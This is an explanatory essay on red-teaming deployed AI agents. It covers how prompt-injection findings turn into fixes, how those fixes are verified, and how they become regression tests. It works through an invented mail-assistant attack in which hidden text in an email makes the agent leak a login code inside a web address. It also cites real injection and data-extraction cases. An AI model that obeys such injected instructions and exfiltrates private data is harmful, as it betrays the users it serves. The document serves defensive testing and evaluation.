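# Whether red-teaming deployed AI agents produces lasting architectural change, and how to show it

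## What is red-teaming of a deployed AI agent, and what counts as lasting architectural change?

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find and report weaknesses. AI companies and outside testers now red-team AI agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read outside content and take actions such as sending mail or running code. Customers already use many of these agents, with access to real mailboxes, files and company systems. When a red team breaks an agent, it reports how, and the company may respond with a fix. It is much less clear whether such fixes change how the agent works or only stop the reported attack, and whether they still hold several product updates later.

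*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the idea of red-teaming back centuries, to warfare and religion. The name dates from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security later adopted the term for teams that break into an organisation's systems at its request.

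### Agents and prompt injection

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) explain in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that it becomes an agent when surrounding software gives it at least tools to act with and a memory that carries over between calls. This software, the harness, feeds the model content, runs the tool calls that the model requests and enforces permissions. It adds the result of each tool call to the text, and the model continues from there in a loop.

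Gertler and colleagues divide the harness into eight components, two of which matter especially for security. Sandboxing sets technical limits on what the agent can access. The permission model determines which actions within those limits run automatically, which need the user's approval and which the harness forbids. Either can fail without the other. For example, an agent can delete the wrong files inside an intact sandbox. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) instead counts tools and the environment as parts of the agent, alongside the model and the harness, but makes the compatible point that an attacker can exploit a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool.

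An invented mail assistant, for example, can read its user's incoming messages, answer questions about them and open links, such as a shop's page showing a delivery date. It cannot send mail. The user asks for a summary of the new messages. One is from a stranger and looks like a supplier's routine note, but a paragraph in the middle tells the assistant to find the latest login code in the mailbox, add it to the end of a certain web address and open that address to "confirm receipt". If the model complies, the harness requests the page and the attacker's server logs the address, including the login code. The user gets a normal-looking summary. Nobody gave the assistant permission to send anything, but its ability to open links lets it send data as part of a web address.

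This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. People usually compare it to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field. Developers can prevent SQL injection by using queries that never let the database treat the field's contents as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models allow no equivalent fix. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's message all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. He thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully eliminate the problem.

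*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a paper on detecting these attacks, distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. The hostile message in the mailbox does nothing if the model never follows it. To succeed, the attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that does harm when the attacker steers it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes these terms from conventional security engineering. For the mail assistant, the source is incoming mail, which anyone who knows the address can send, and the sink is the link-opening tool.

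The invented attack resembles real ones. OpenAI reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as a follow-up about restructuring materials. The email claimed that the assistant had full authorisation and asked it to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing with one user request, the attack worked half the time.

### How red-teaming differs from neighbouring kinds of test

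A benchmark scores a system on a fixed set of cases. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) compares benchmark evaluation to running a program's existing tests, and red-teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. A benchmark for the mail assistant might run 500 stored hostile messages and count the leaks. A red team would study how the assistant handles links, notice that login codes arrive by mail, and write a new message to exploit that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes adapting to the particular system as a key advantage of red-teaming, but it also reports doubts about reproducibility, because results vary with the team's members, instructions and number of rounds.

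Penetration testing is close to red-teaming. It is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, usually with agreed targets and with the defenders informed, whereas a traditional red team may arrive unannounced and also trick the staff. The difference blurs with agents, because a good attack often combines manipulating the model with exploiting an ordinary software weakness. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe a Microsoft operation that did both. The team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify internal functions, used another injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the borders between red-teaming, penetration testing and bug bounties as still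 unsettled, which seems right.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to reward outsiders for reports that meet published rules. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its content rules. It covers attacker text that hijacks an agent, but only if the behaviour reproduces at least 50% of the time. A message that made the mail assistant leak a login code one time in ten would not qualify, even though it would be useful to an attacker who could send it to ten thousand addresses.

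### What changes once the agent is in use

Results from a laboratory set-up may not carry over to the product, because an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its harness. Gertler and colleagues cite a preliminary result from OpenAI that its models' measured propensity to compromise systems outside their assigned scope could fall more than a hundredfold when a production harness and system prompt replaced the research set-up. This is the developer's own figure from a single evaluation, so it does not justify scaling down other laboratory results by the same amount. Even so, a finding (one demonstrated weakness, recorded with the conditions in which it was shown) has to include the configuration as well as the model's name.

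A deployed agent also has real permissions, often more than anyone intended. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) reports that an initial inventory of an agent's tools frequently reveals capabilities beyond the product team's intended use. ZwillGen is a law firm that sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the mail assistant is an example of how easily this happens. Its developers added a tool for checking delivery dates, and that tool could also send data out of the mailbox.

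Testers cannot send hostile messages to real customers' mailboxes, so they use test accounts and agree beforehand on data boundaries, prohibited actions and conditions for stopping. Attacks can still spread beyond the test. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that after an internal exercise in February 2026, staff shared a working malicious prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team added a marker string to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

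Finally, the product keeps changing while the testers work and after they leave. The company replaces the model, adds tools and rewrites instructions, so a finding from March may apply to an agent that no longer exists in May.

### Four levels of response to a finding

Suppose the red team reports the login-code leak. At Microsoft, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the red team only identifies the risk, and product teams develop the mitigations. So the people who understand the attack best may have little say in which of several very different responses the product team chooses.

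The easiest change is to an instruction or filter. The product team adds a line to the assistant's standing instructions that forbids putting mailbox contents into web addresses, or installs a filter that discards messages resembling the reported one. These changes are patches, which block the reported attack and its close variants. The model receives a standing instruction as text alongside the attacker's text, and Gertler and colleagues state explicitly that such guidance is not an enforced rule. David C warns against filters for known bad phrases because attackers can rephrase endlessly. OpenAI says that filters that use a model to classify incoming content usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising a plausible business email as hostile is about as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

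Retraining the model goes further, and the gains can be large. The company trains the model on many hostile messages until it ignores the instructions in them, even in wordings that nobody had written down. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark from the company Gray Swan, and in 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts.

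Narrowing a permission removes a capability. If the mail assistant can no longer open links, this leak cannot happen, however persuasive the message is. But the user then has to look up her own delivery dates, so companies are tempted to use partial restrictions, which are weaker than they look. The assistant might open only approved sites, but an attacker may have an account on one of them. Anthropic describes files leaving its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, this way, through Anthropic's own approved address. The assistant might instead ask before opening each link, but the user may approve a harmful request, since users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of the permission requests they saw.

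Redesigning the path between untrusted content and actions keeps the tool but changes what can influence it. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. In the mail assistant, the harness would disable link-opening once a stranger's message entered the conversation and keep it disabled until a new conversation began. The user could still ask for a delivery date, but not in the same session as a stranger's mail. The model couldn't override this because the switch is outside it.

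### Which of these are architectural

An architectural change alters what the agent can read, reach or do, or how untrusted content can affect its actions, and it holds regardless of what the model outputs. Examples include narrowing the agent's permissions and redesigning the paths through which untrusted content can affect its actions. A new instruction does not count, nor does a filter that must recognise an attack to stop it.

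Whether retraining counts as lasting architectural change is disputed. A serious argument for counting it is that, unlike a patch for a single attack, it improves resistance to many attacks at once. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, and that a separate check on outgoing links covers the cases where the model is convinced.

The argument against counting retraining as architectural change is that it guarantees nothing in any single case. In Anthropic's words, model-layer defences shape only what the agent "tends to do". If the benchmark rate carried over to the mail assistant (it need not), one hostile message to each of 100,000 users would still produce about 100 leaks. With link-opening switched off, the same campaign would produce none by that route. This is a good reason to class retraining separately, as a model-level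 change. The classification doesn't rank usefulness, since a well-retrained model may well prevent more harm than a carelessly drawn list of approved sites.

A control in the harness counts as architectural only if the limit it sets doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't qualify, because the classifier it puts between the agent and its commands is itself a model. By Anthropic's figures, that classifier misses about 17% of the overeager actions it should stop.

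### What makes a change lasting

A change is lasting when the original attack fails, new attacks of the same class fail, and both remain true after later releases.

These attacks succeed only some of the time, so the original attack can fail after a fix even if the fix did nothing. An attack that worked in half of all attempts has a 3% chance of failing five times in a row by luck, but for one that worked in a tenth of attempts the chance is 59%, so five failed attempts would be weak evidence that the fix worked.

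For new attacks, the result depends on how broadly the tester defines the class. A simple filter could block nearly all "messages that ask for login codes". It is more honest to define the class by source and sink, as any incoming mail that gets the assistant to open a web address carrying private data. Under that definition, an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to get past it, can switch language, hide the text in an attachment or go after bank details instead.

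Later releases can accidentally undo a fix. Gertler and colleagues point out that harnesses change between releases and between runs, and sometimes within a run, when agents edit their own tools and configuration. They also describe the "rug pull", in which a tool changes after vetting but is still trusted. For the mail assistant, a new feature that loads preview images could reopen the leak, because loading an image also sends a request to a web address.

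A fix is therefore stated once the company announces it, and verified once someone has rerun the attack often enough against the changed version and the attack has failed. A test on release day cannot show that the fix is lasting.

### Change, cause and risk

Suppose developers remove the mail assistant's link-opening tool a month after the red team's report. The change itself is easiest to show, using release notes and a retest. Showing that the red team's finding caused it requires separate evidence, because the developers may already have planned the removal and companies rebuild agents for many reasons. For example, Anthropic substantially redesigned Claude Cowork by moving its control loop out of its virtual machine because start-up failures kept making the product unusable. Crediting a red team with a change requires dated records that connect its finding to the decision.

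Showing that the change reduced risk is harder still. Attackers may move to another sink, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives mathematical limits on such evidence. It audits eight evaluation suites and concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A few hundred clean trials of the repaired mail assistant would all but rule out a leak rate of one message in ten, but would provide almost no evidence about a rate of one in a million.

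## What should a red-team programme produce, and what proves that a finding changed the code?

A red team that wants dated records linking its findings to later changes has to create most of them during testing. A year later, the engineers may have moved to other teams, and nobody may remember why they removed a tool.

### What the programme should leave behind

A red-team programme should produce a threat model and a scope before any attack begins. The threat model describes who might attack the agent, what they can reach and what they want. The scope records the limits agreed with the testers. Readers need both to interpret what the team didn't find. For example, if nobody tested attachments, a report with no findings about them isn't evidence that they are safe.

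The red team should save a full trace of each attack as it happens, logging everything the model received, every tool call it requested and what the harness did with each request. A screenshot can show that a login code leaked, but testers need the trace to work out which content steered the model. They use the trace to write a finding record and build a test fixture, which is a stored, repeatable set-up of agent, data, tools and attack, with a rule that decides whether the attack succeeded. Developers can then reproduce the leak without asking the red team to repeat it.

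The record of each repair should include the root cause, the name of the person responsible, the fix and a retest. The company will leave some weaknesses open because the fix costs too much or removes a feature people want. For these, someone with authority over the product should sign an acceptance of the risk that expires on a set date. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, writes in its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) that many organisations leave weaknesses in AI applications open through "conscious or unconscious tradeoffs" as they hurry to market. Requiring a signature at least makes the trade-off conscious, and the expiry date makes the company review the risk later, when the agent may have new tools.

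*AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, part of Amazon Web Services' (AWS) guidance for companies that run agents, gives similar advice. It lists untracked findings as a common mistake, because the assessment then "produces work but no posture improvement". AWS recommends keeping attack scenarios, results and repair progress in storage that preserves old versions. It sells such storage, but any system with a change history would do. AWS also recommends that attackers and defenders review the results together, which would help at companies such as Microsoft, where finding and fixing are separate jobs.

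### A complete finding record

The record below is fictional, like the mail assistant. It covers the login-code leak from the day the team found it to the latest release.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and date | MA-014, 3 March |
| Weakness | Incoming mail can make the assistant send private mailbox data to an outside server |
| Configuration | Assistant release 4.2; model snapshot of 10 February; standing instructions version 31; tools for reading mail and opening links, both running without user approval |
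| Source and sink | Source: any incoming message. Sink: the link-opening tool |
| Conditions | The attacker knows the address, the mailbox holds a login code, and the user asks for a summary of new mail |
| Attack | One message posing as a supplier's note; text and full traces stored with the fixture |
| Success rule | The testers' server receives a request whose address contains the planted code |
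| Result | 12 leaks in 40 attempts, one message per attempt; no leaks in 40 attempts with a harmless version of the message |
| Severity | High: the code can let an attacker into the user's account on another service |
| Root cause | The harness opens any address the model requests, even after the model has read a stranger's text |
| Owner and deadline | Lead engineer for the assistant's tools (by name), 3 April |
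| Change | The harness switches off link-opening once a message from outside the user's contacts enters the conversation. Architectural. The commit cites MA-014; release 4.3, 28 March |
| Retest | 9 April, by a tester who did not write the fix: no leaks in 200 attempts with the original message or in 300 with new ones. In the first 200, the model requested the link 61 times and the harness refused every time |
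| Later releases | The fixture runs on every release; latest clean run on release 4.6, 2 July |
| Risk left open | An attacker who has taken over a contact's account can still use this route. The head of product accepted this on 12 April; the acceptance lapses on 12 October |

The count of 61 refused requests is probably the most useful number in the record, though it is easy to leave out. The model still acted on the message about as often as before (31% of attempts, against 30% in March), so the switch in the harness stopped the leaks. If the record gave only the count of zero leaks, a reader could not rule out that a model update had stopped them and that the switch had never blocked a request. The harmless version of the message shows that the hostile paragraph caused the leak, rather than a general tendency of the assistant to open links in supplier mail.

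### Where the chain breaks

For a finding to make a lasting difference, people have to diagnose its root cause, change the product and test the change. Someone other than the tester then has to retest it, and the change has to survive later releases. Any of these steps can fail, and some of the best-documented failures come from older kinds of security testing.

A correct finding can get an unhelpful diagnosis. "The model obeyed a hostile message" is a true account of MA-014, but it would lead the owner to add a line to the standing instructions, which is a patch. The diagnosis "The harness opens any address the model requests" would instead lead to an architectural change. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has had trouble diagnosing failures in its own tests. It sends undercover testers through airport checkpoints with guns and simulated bombs, and when a screener misses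 one, the tester records why. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aviation Security* (2019) that testers chose root causes inconsistently and perhaps incorrectly, which made the data less useful for correcting the failures.

An organisation may fail to act even on a well-diagnosed vulnerability. In 2015, TSA created a central process to assign each system-wide vulnerability to an office responsible for addressing it, and its Inspection office submitted nine. According to GAO, none had reached formal resolution through that process by September 2018. TSA had closed one after two years because the responsible office had changed its policies in response to interim findings. The other eight had been in progress for between four months and two and a half years, and TSA had taken four, five and seven months to assign three of them to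 an office. Officials attributed delays of more than two years on two of the vulnerabilities largely to changes in leadership or staff.

Only three of the nine weaknesses concerned checkpoint and baggage screening, and TSA had put interim measures in place for some. But GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) had already concluded a decade earlier that TSA could do better at mitigating the weaknesses its covert tests uncovered.

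Developers can also identify a fix and never implement it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes a US military test report in which a weapons programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. The testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Programme officials told GAO that they had identified a solution but had not implemented it, which they attributed to contractor error. In another test report, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

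Some changes go in but don't work. GAO describes a weapon system whose developers had given ordinary users and administrators different access rights, but had left the system's internal communications unencrypted. An ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password and log in with them. A test that checked only whether the access rights existed would have passed. The equivalent mistake with the mail assistant would be to search only its replies for the login code. The test has to monitor the sink, because the replies wouldn't contain the code if it left through a web address.

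The retest can fail because the wrong people run it or because it comes too late to affect the decision. Engineers who have spent two weeks on one hostile message tend to build a fix for that message and test it with the same message, so the retest needs different people and new attacks. TSA tried to make its testing independent by having headquarters staff repeat tests that airport staff ran on their own checkpoints. It later decided that neither group's results were reliable enough for national analysis, and in March 2020 it started a new programme with specially trained teams and standardised test items. GAO also notes that TSA's testers might follow up on a fix in some cases, but only after TSA had closed the vulnerability, when the fix had been stated but not yet verified.

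A verified fix must also keep working in later releases. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that a new model version, a revised prompt template or an updated set of documents can alter behaviour without a visible change to the product's own code. Developers rerun regression tests on each new version to check whether an old weakness has returned, but these tests will miss such changes if only a code release triggers them. The switch in MA-014 is less exposed than most fixes because it doesn't depend on the model, but it works only if every outgoing request passes through it, and some, such as image previews, might not.

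Some users may also be running the old version. Officials from one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to apply patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. A company that hosts its agent can update everyone at once, but an agent that users install on their own computers may have the same lag.

### Grades of evidence for a change

Outsiders rarely see a record like MA-014, so they have to judge from what the company makes public. Some kinds of public evidence support much stronger conclusions than others.

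The weakest evidence that a finding changed the code is a company's statement that it has strengthened its protections. Without a date, a version or a description of the mechanism, readers cannot check the statement, so it shows only that the company claims to have made a fix.

A dated release note is better because it ties the change to a version, so someone with access to the old and new versions can compare them. Many notes are too vague for readers to distinguish a new filter from a redesigned harness. But even a vague note can disprove a claim that a finding caused a change, if its date shows that the change shipped before the red team reported the finding.

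A public advisory is a formal notice of a vulnerability. A good one names the weakness, the affected versions and the version that contains the fix, and it often credits whoever reported the problem. This links a particular finding to a particular release, and because the advisory is public, the reporter can object if the account is wrong. Readers still have to trust the company's claim that the fix works.

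A commit that cites the finding is stronger evidence still. A commit is a recorded change to a program's source code, with an author and a date. Readers can see what changed and judge whether the change is architectural. A commit is also the best of these kinds of evidence that the finding caused the change, because the engineer gave the reason at the time rather than in a later blog post. Most commercial agents have private source code, so outsiders can seldom see these commits. A commit alone also doesn't show that the change reached customers.

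An outside retest ranks highest of the five. Someone with no stake in the result attacks the released version with the original message and with new ones. Only this retest lets customers learn whether the fix works without trusting the company, but it doesn't show why the company made the change. The strongest case therefore combines a retest with a commit or another dated record of the decision, and even that covers only the version the outsiders tested.

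TSA's response to GAO shows that these grades are easy to confuse. In 2019 TSA revised the charter of its vulnerability process. A committee must now find an owner for each vulnerability within 60 days, an executive sponsor must answer for it, and leadership reviews progress every quarter and takes over cases that miss their milestones. The public page for GAO's *Aviation Security* now lists all nine recommendations as closed and implemented. This is better evidence than TSA's own statement because an outside body checked. For the recommendations on the vulnerability process, however, GAO checked the revised charter, which is good evidence of a better process but only weak evidence that TSA has dealt with the vulnerabilities that prompted the complaint.

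### The reversal test

A company that controls its own code can check more directly by undoing the change, rerunning the fixture and seeing whether the attack returns. For MA-014, the team would run release 4.6 in a test environment with only the new switch turned off and send the original message 200 times. If the leaks return, and stop again when the team turns the switch back on, the switch blocks the attack in that release.

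The team has to keep the model fixed during the comparison, because retraining may also have changed the result. Suppose that with the switch off, the February model leaks in 30% of attempts and a newer July model in 8%, and that with the switch on, neither leaks. The team would find that the switch removes 30 percentage points if it ran the reversal on the February model, but only 8 if it used the July model. Each figure is correct for its model, so anyone who reports a reversal should name the model.

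If the attack never succeeds with the switch removed, something else now stops that message, perhaps the retrained model. Deleting the switch on that evidence would be rash, because a different message might still work. The sensible next step is to attack the version without the switch using new messages.

Not every change can be undone this neatly. Retraining can't be switched off the way a control in the harness can, and going back to an earlier model changes many other things at once. A redesign that replaced half the harness may be just as hard to isolate. Outsiders usually can't run the test because they can't turn off individual controls inside someone else's product.

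A successful reversal also doesn't show why the developers made the change, since the test would give the same result if they had planned the switch since January. To show that the finding prompted the change, the company needs dated documents: a finding that came before the decision, a decision that cites it, and earlier plans that don't include the change. If the earlier plans do include it, the finding may still have brought it forward, so that a switch planned for December shipped in March. That is a real effect, but a smaller one than prompting the change.

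TSA has a documented case of this kind. According to agency documents that GAO reviewed, officials analysed covert-test results on X-ray screening in early 2016, piloted new procedures at several airports and saw detection improve. The documents cite the test data as the reason for the later rule that passengers take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags. That stated reason and the order of events are about as much as records can establish.

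An experiment could measure how much the reports themselves contribute to fixes. A company with many findings could send a random half to the product teams immediately, hold back the rest for three months, and then compare how many weaknesses the teams had removed in each half. But this would mean deliberately leaving known weaknesses open, which would be hard to defend for anything as serious as MA-014.

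### How often findings go unfixed

GAO's cases, which come from individual test reports and a set of nine vulnerabilities, show that organisations leave known weaknesses open, but not how often. For AI applications, the closest thing to a rate comes from Cobalt's customers.

Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests that Cobalt ran at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Customers resolved 38% of the high-risk findings from tests of AI and language-model applications. This was the lowest share for any type of test, though it was up from 21% a year earlier. These tests also rated 32% of their findings high risk, compared with 12% across all tests.

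The report's other headline figure is that the typical organisation resolves 86% of its high-risk findings. This is not directly comparable with the 38%, which describes a type of test rather than a typical organisation. The previous edition, Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), allows a closer comparison. In that data, customers resolved 69% of serious findings overall and 21% of those from AI tests. The gap is large in both comparisons. The rise from 21% to 38% is harder to interpret, because the two editions draw on overlapping years of tests and some of the improvement may be old findings that customers fixed late.

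Cobalt's explanation in *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* is that many of the problems lie inside the language model, which customers usually buy from another company and can't repair themselves. This is plausible, and it matches the distinction between model-level and architectural change. A customer can't retrain someone else's model, but it can restrict what the model can reach, and Cobalt suggests blocking the model's access to data. I doubt this explains everything, though.

 

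In Cobalt's 2024 tests of AI applications, the most common finding at any severity was SQL injection, at 19.4%, which developers have known how to prevent for years. Prompt injection accounted for 11.5%. The resolution rates therefore cover all kinds of flaws in AI applications, including ordinary web flaws, and are weak evidence about prompt injection in agents.

Cobalt sells the continuous penetration testing it recommends, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. It reports that organisations with a continuous programme resolve 45% of critical findings within three days, against 10% for those that test mainly to satisfy compliance rules. Organisations that pay for continuous testing may also have bigger security teams, so the testing may not explain the difference. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) also claims that two serious AI vulnerabilities stay open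 for every one that customers fix. At a resolution rate of 38%, the number is about 1.6, so the rounding favours Cobalt.

### Programme measures and how to game them

The closure rate is the share of reported findings that the company has closed, and its meaning depends on what counts as "closed". Suppose a programme reports 40 findings and closes 30, a rate of 75%. If managers closed 12 of those by accepting the risk, developers changed something in only 18 cases, or 45% of all findings. If testers have confirmed 9 of those 18 fixes by retesting, only 22.5% of findings have a verified fix. A company that wants to look good will publish the 75%. It can raise that rate further by splitting one easy finding into five or by discouraging testers from filing hard ones.

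Time to fix is usually an average over only the findings that developers have fixed, which can be misleading. In Cobalt's 2025 figures, customers took a mean of 19 days to resolve serious findings in AI applications, the fastest of any test type, but they resolved only 21% of them. Cobalt reads the speed as a sign that customers were fixing the easy problems.

Half-life is a better measure than average time to fix. Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the number of days an organisation takes to fix half its findings, counting those still open. A company that has fixed 21 of 100 findings received on the same day may have an average time to fix of 19 days, but it has not yet reached its half-life. Among Cobalt's customers, the half-life for high-risk findings was 10 days in the best tenth of organisations and 249 days in the worst tenth. A company can still game the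 measure by downgrading a hard-to-fix finding to medium risk, or by closing it and opening a new one to restart the count of days.

Tracking the share of fixes that are architectural discourages teams from answering every finding with another line of instructions. Teams can inflate this share by calling a model-based filter "architectural" because it sits in the harness, or by removing tools that nobody used. A reviewer from outside the product team should therefore assign the label, and only to fixes whose limits hold whatever the model outputs. A target of 100% would be a mistake, since retraining is sometimes more useful.

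Recurrence by class comes closest to measuring whether changes last. It is the share of closed attack classes, each defined by source and sink, in which an attack succeeds again in a later test. The simplest way to lower the rate is to stop testing. If a company has closed ten classes, retests four and finds that one has returned, it could report a rate of 10%, even though the rate among the retested classes is 25% and the status of the other six is unknown. Defining classes narrowly also lowers the rate, because a leak through a preview image then counts as a new class instead of the return of an old one.

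Results can also depend on who reports them. In the survey that accompanies the 2026 penetration-test data, 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, while 15% of the practitioners doing the work agreed. Measures drawn from finding records and retests are less exposed to this problem than those drawn from managers' reports.

### What companies publish, and what the law makes them document

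In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues looked for this sort of information in public accounts of red-teaming exercises and in the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, the system tested, the people and resources involved and the decisions that followed. There was no agreed standard for what a team should report, so readers often could not tell what an exercise had covered or what it led to. The paper proposes questions for organisers, including who is responsible for mitigating the risks and how they will check that the mitigation works.

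The situation has partly improved. AWS, among others, now advises companies to track findings through to repair, and Anthropic publishes attack success rates with the number of attempts, which makes the rates much easier to interpret. But a model's success rate doesn't show what happened to any particular finding. Cobalt tracks findings to resolution but publishes only anonymous totals, so nobody can use them to check a named product.

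European law covers part of the gap. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models on the market, to conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate those risks. They must also track and document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the authorities without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to document their evaluations, the results and the safety mitigations they have implemented, and to keep that documentation for at least ten years.

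Neither text requires a record that links each finding to a specific change in the code. The duties fall on the provider of the model, so a company that builds a mail assistant on someone else's model would usually be outside Article 55, even when the fault lies in its own harness, as in MA-014.

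## How does a successful attack become a regression test?

In March, the red team's message made the mail assistant leak a login code in 12 of 40 attempts. For that message to become a regression test, engineers must be able to repeat the attack months later on a different release and get a comparable result. They need a fixture that keeps everything around the assistant the same, a rule for deciding whether the attack worked, and enough runs for a result with no leaks to count as evidence.

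### Building the fixture

The testers first fill a test mailbox with, say, 30 invented messages, one of which contains a login code. They save this mailbox and restore it before every run, because an assistant that files mail or marks it as read changes the conditions for the next run. They also set the clock to the same time before each run so that "new mail" always means the same messages. The login code should be different in each run, because otherwise a delayed request from an earlier run could look like a new leak.

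The link-opening tool has to work, but the testers send its requests to their own server, which logs each address and returns a stored page. They keep the tool's name, description and permissions the same as in the product, because the model processes the name and description before it acts.

The hostile message goes where a stranger could put it, in this case the inbox. Its position there also matters. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with average success of up to 70% against OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the hostile message is last in the inbox in March and tenth in July, the two results are not comparable.

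The finding record lists the versions of the model, the harness and the standing instructions, and the testers add the model's sampling settings. They reproduce the original finding using the March versions and settings. For a regression test, they swap in the new release and keep the mailbox, the hostile message and the user's request ("Summarise my new mail") the same.

A simulated mailbox leaves out parts of the real product, so testing on one wouldn't reveal, for example, that the real mail window loads preview images. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, criticise existing evaluations as often small, purely simulated or limited to a few channels, and offer a benchmark that runs in a production-like set-up that the testers control. A sensible compromise is to run the test hundreds of times on the simulated mailbox, which takes few resources to run, and less often on a full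 copy of the product with test accounts.

### Judging by what left the system

The attack succeeds if the testers' server receives a request whose address contains that run's login code. The assistant's reply to the user doesn't affect the result, because the assistant can leak the code and still give a normal-looking reply. It could also say it had "confirmed receipt" without opening anything.

Debenedetti and colleagues argue against using a second language model to read the trace and decide whether the attack worked, because an injection that hijacks the agent may hijack the judge as well. Checking the server log with a fixed rule avoids this risk, though testers have to write a rule for every fixture.

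Fixed rules also produce errors. If the hostile message asks for the code backwards, or split across two requests, a search for the exact code will miss the leak. The rule should cover such encodings, and the testers should separately count all requests to the attacker's address, with or without the code. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, uses two counts of this kind. Its strict rule doesn't count a bank transfer to the wrong account as a successful attack, while its relaxed rule also counts failed attempts at the harmful action. The strict count is closer to the harm done, but the relaxed count better shows how often the model still follows an attacker's instructions.

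A rule can also count harmless actions as successful attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) examined Agent Security Bench, a public set of tests that counts any call to certain tools as a successful attack. Several of those tools do something harmless, so a defence that rightly allows the call gets a lower score.

A yes-or-no rule suits a regression test well, as long as the testers keep the full traces, because the test has to end in a decision about whether to release. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, objects that four of the five benchmarks it compares rely mainly on such rules, which it considers too coarse. That objection is fair for research on how attacks work.

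### Checking that the assistant still works

Each run also needs to check that the user got her summary. Otherwise, an assistant that crashes on start-up or refuses to read mail from strangers would pass the test because it leaks nothing. The testers can plant a few facts in the harmless messages, such as an invoice amount and a meeting time, and check that the summary contains them.

AgentDojo, a public test bed from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, builds this pairing into every case. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, and stores the contents of each as data that the agent's tools can read and change. Each user task has a utility function, and each attacker goal has a security function. When the agent stops, both functions inspect its output and compare the data before and after the run, and each returns yes or no. One attacker goal, which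 is close to the mail assistant's leak, is to make the agent send a Facebook security code from the user's inbox to an outside address. The first version combined 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals into 629 cases, and later versions have 949.

The security score has to be paired with a task-completion score because a defense can block attacks and also keep the agent from finishing its work. When Debenedetti and colleagues gave GPT-4o a detector that stops the agent whenever it flags a possible injection, the attack success rate fell to about 8%. But the agent completed the user's task in only 21% of the attacked cases, compared with 50% without the detector.

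Testers should also record the two results together for each run. *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, notes that AgentDojo's measures are not mutually exclusive, because an agent can do the user's job and the attacker's job in the same run. The mail assistant did this when it leaked the code and still wrote a good summary. A run should pass only if the summary is right and nothing leaked.

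The choice of user task can hide what a fix breaks. A user who only wants a summary never needs the link-opening tool, so this fixture would show no loss from the new switch in the harness. A second fixture should have the user ask when her parcel will come. The testers should expect this request to fail in a conversation that already contains a stranger's mail, and check that it works in a new conversation.

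### Why a clean run proves little

Ordinary software tests rely on the same input always giving the same output. Zhou points out that machine-learning systems don't meet this condition and that testers often have to define correct behaviour statistically.

If an attack works with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 5% of the time will therefore fail 20 times in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and a team that relied on those 20 runs would miss the weakness.

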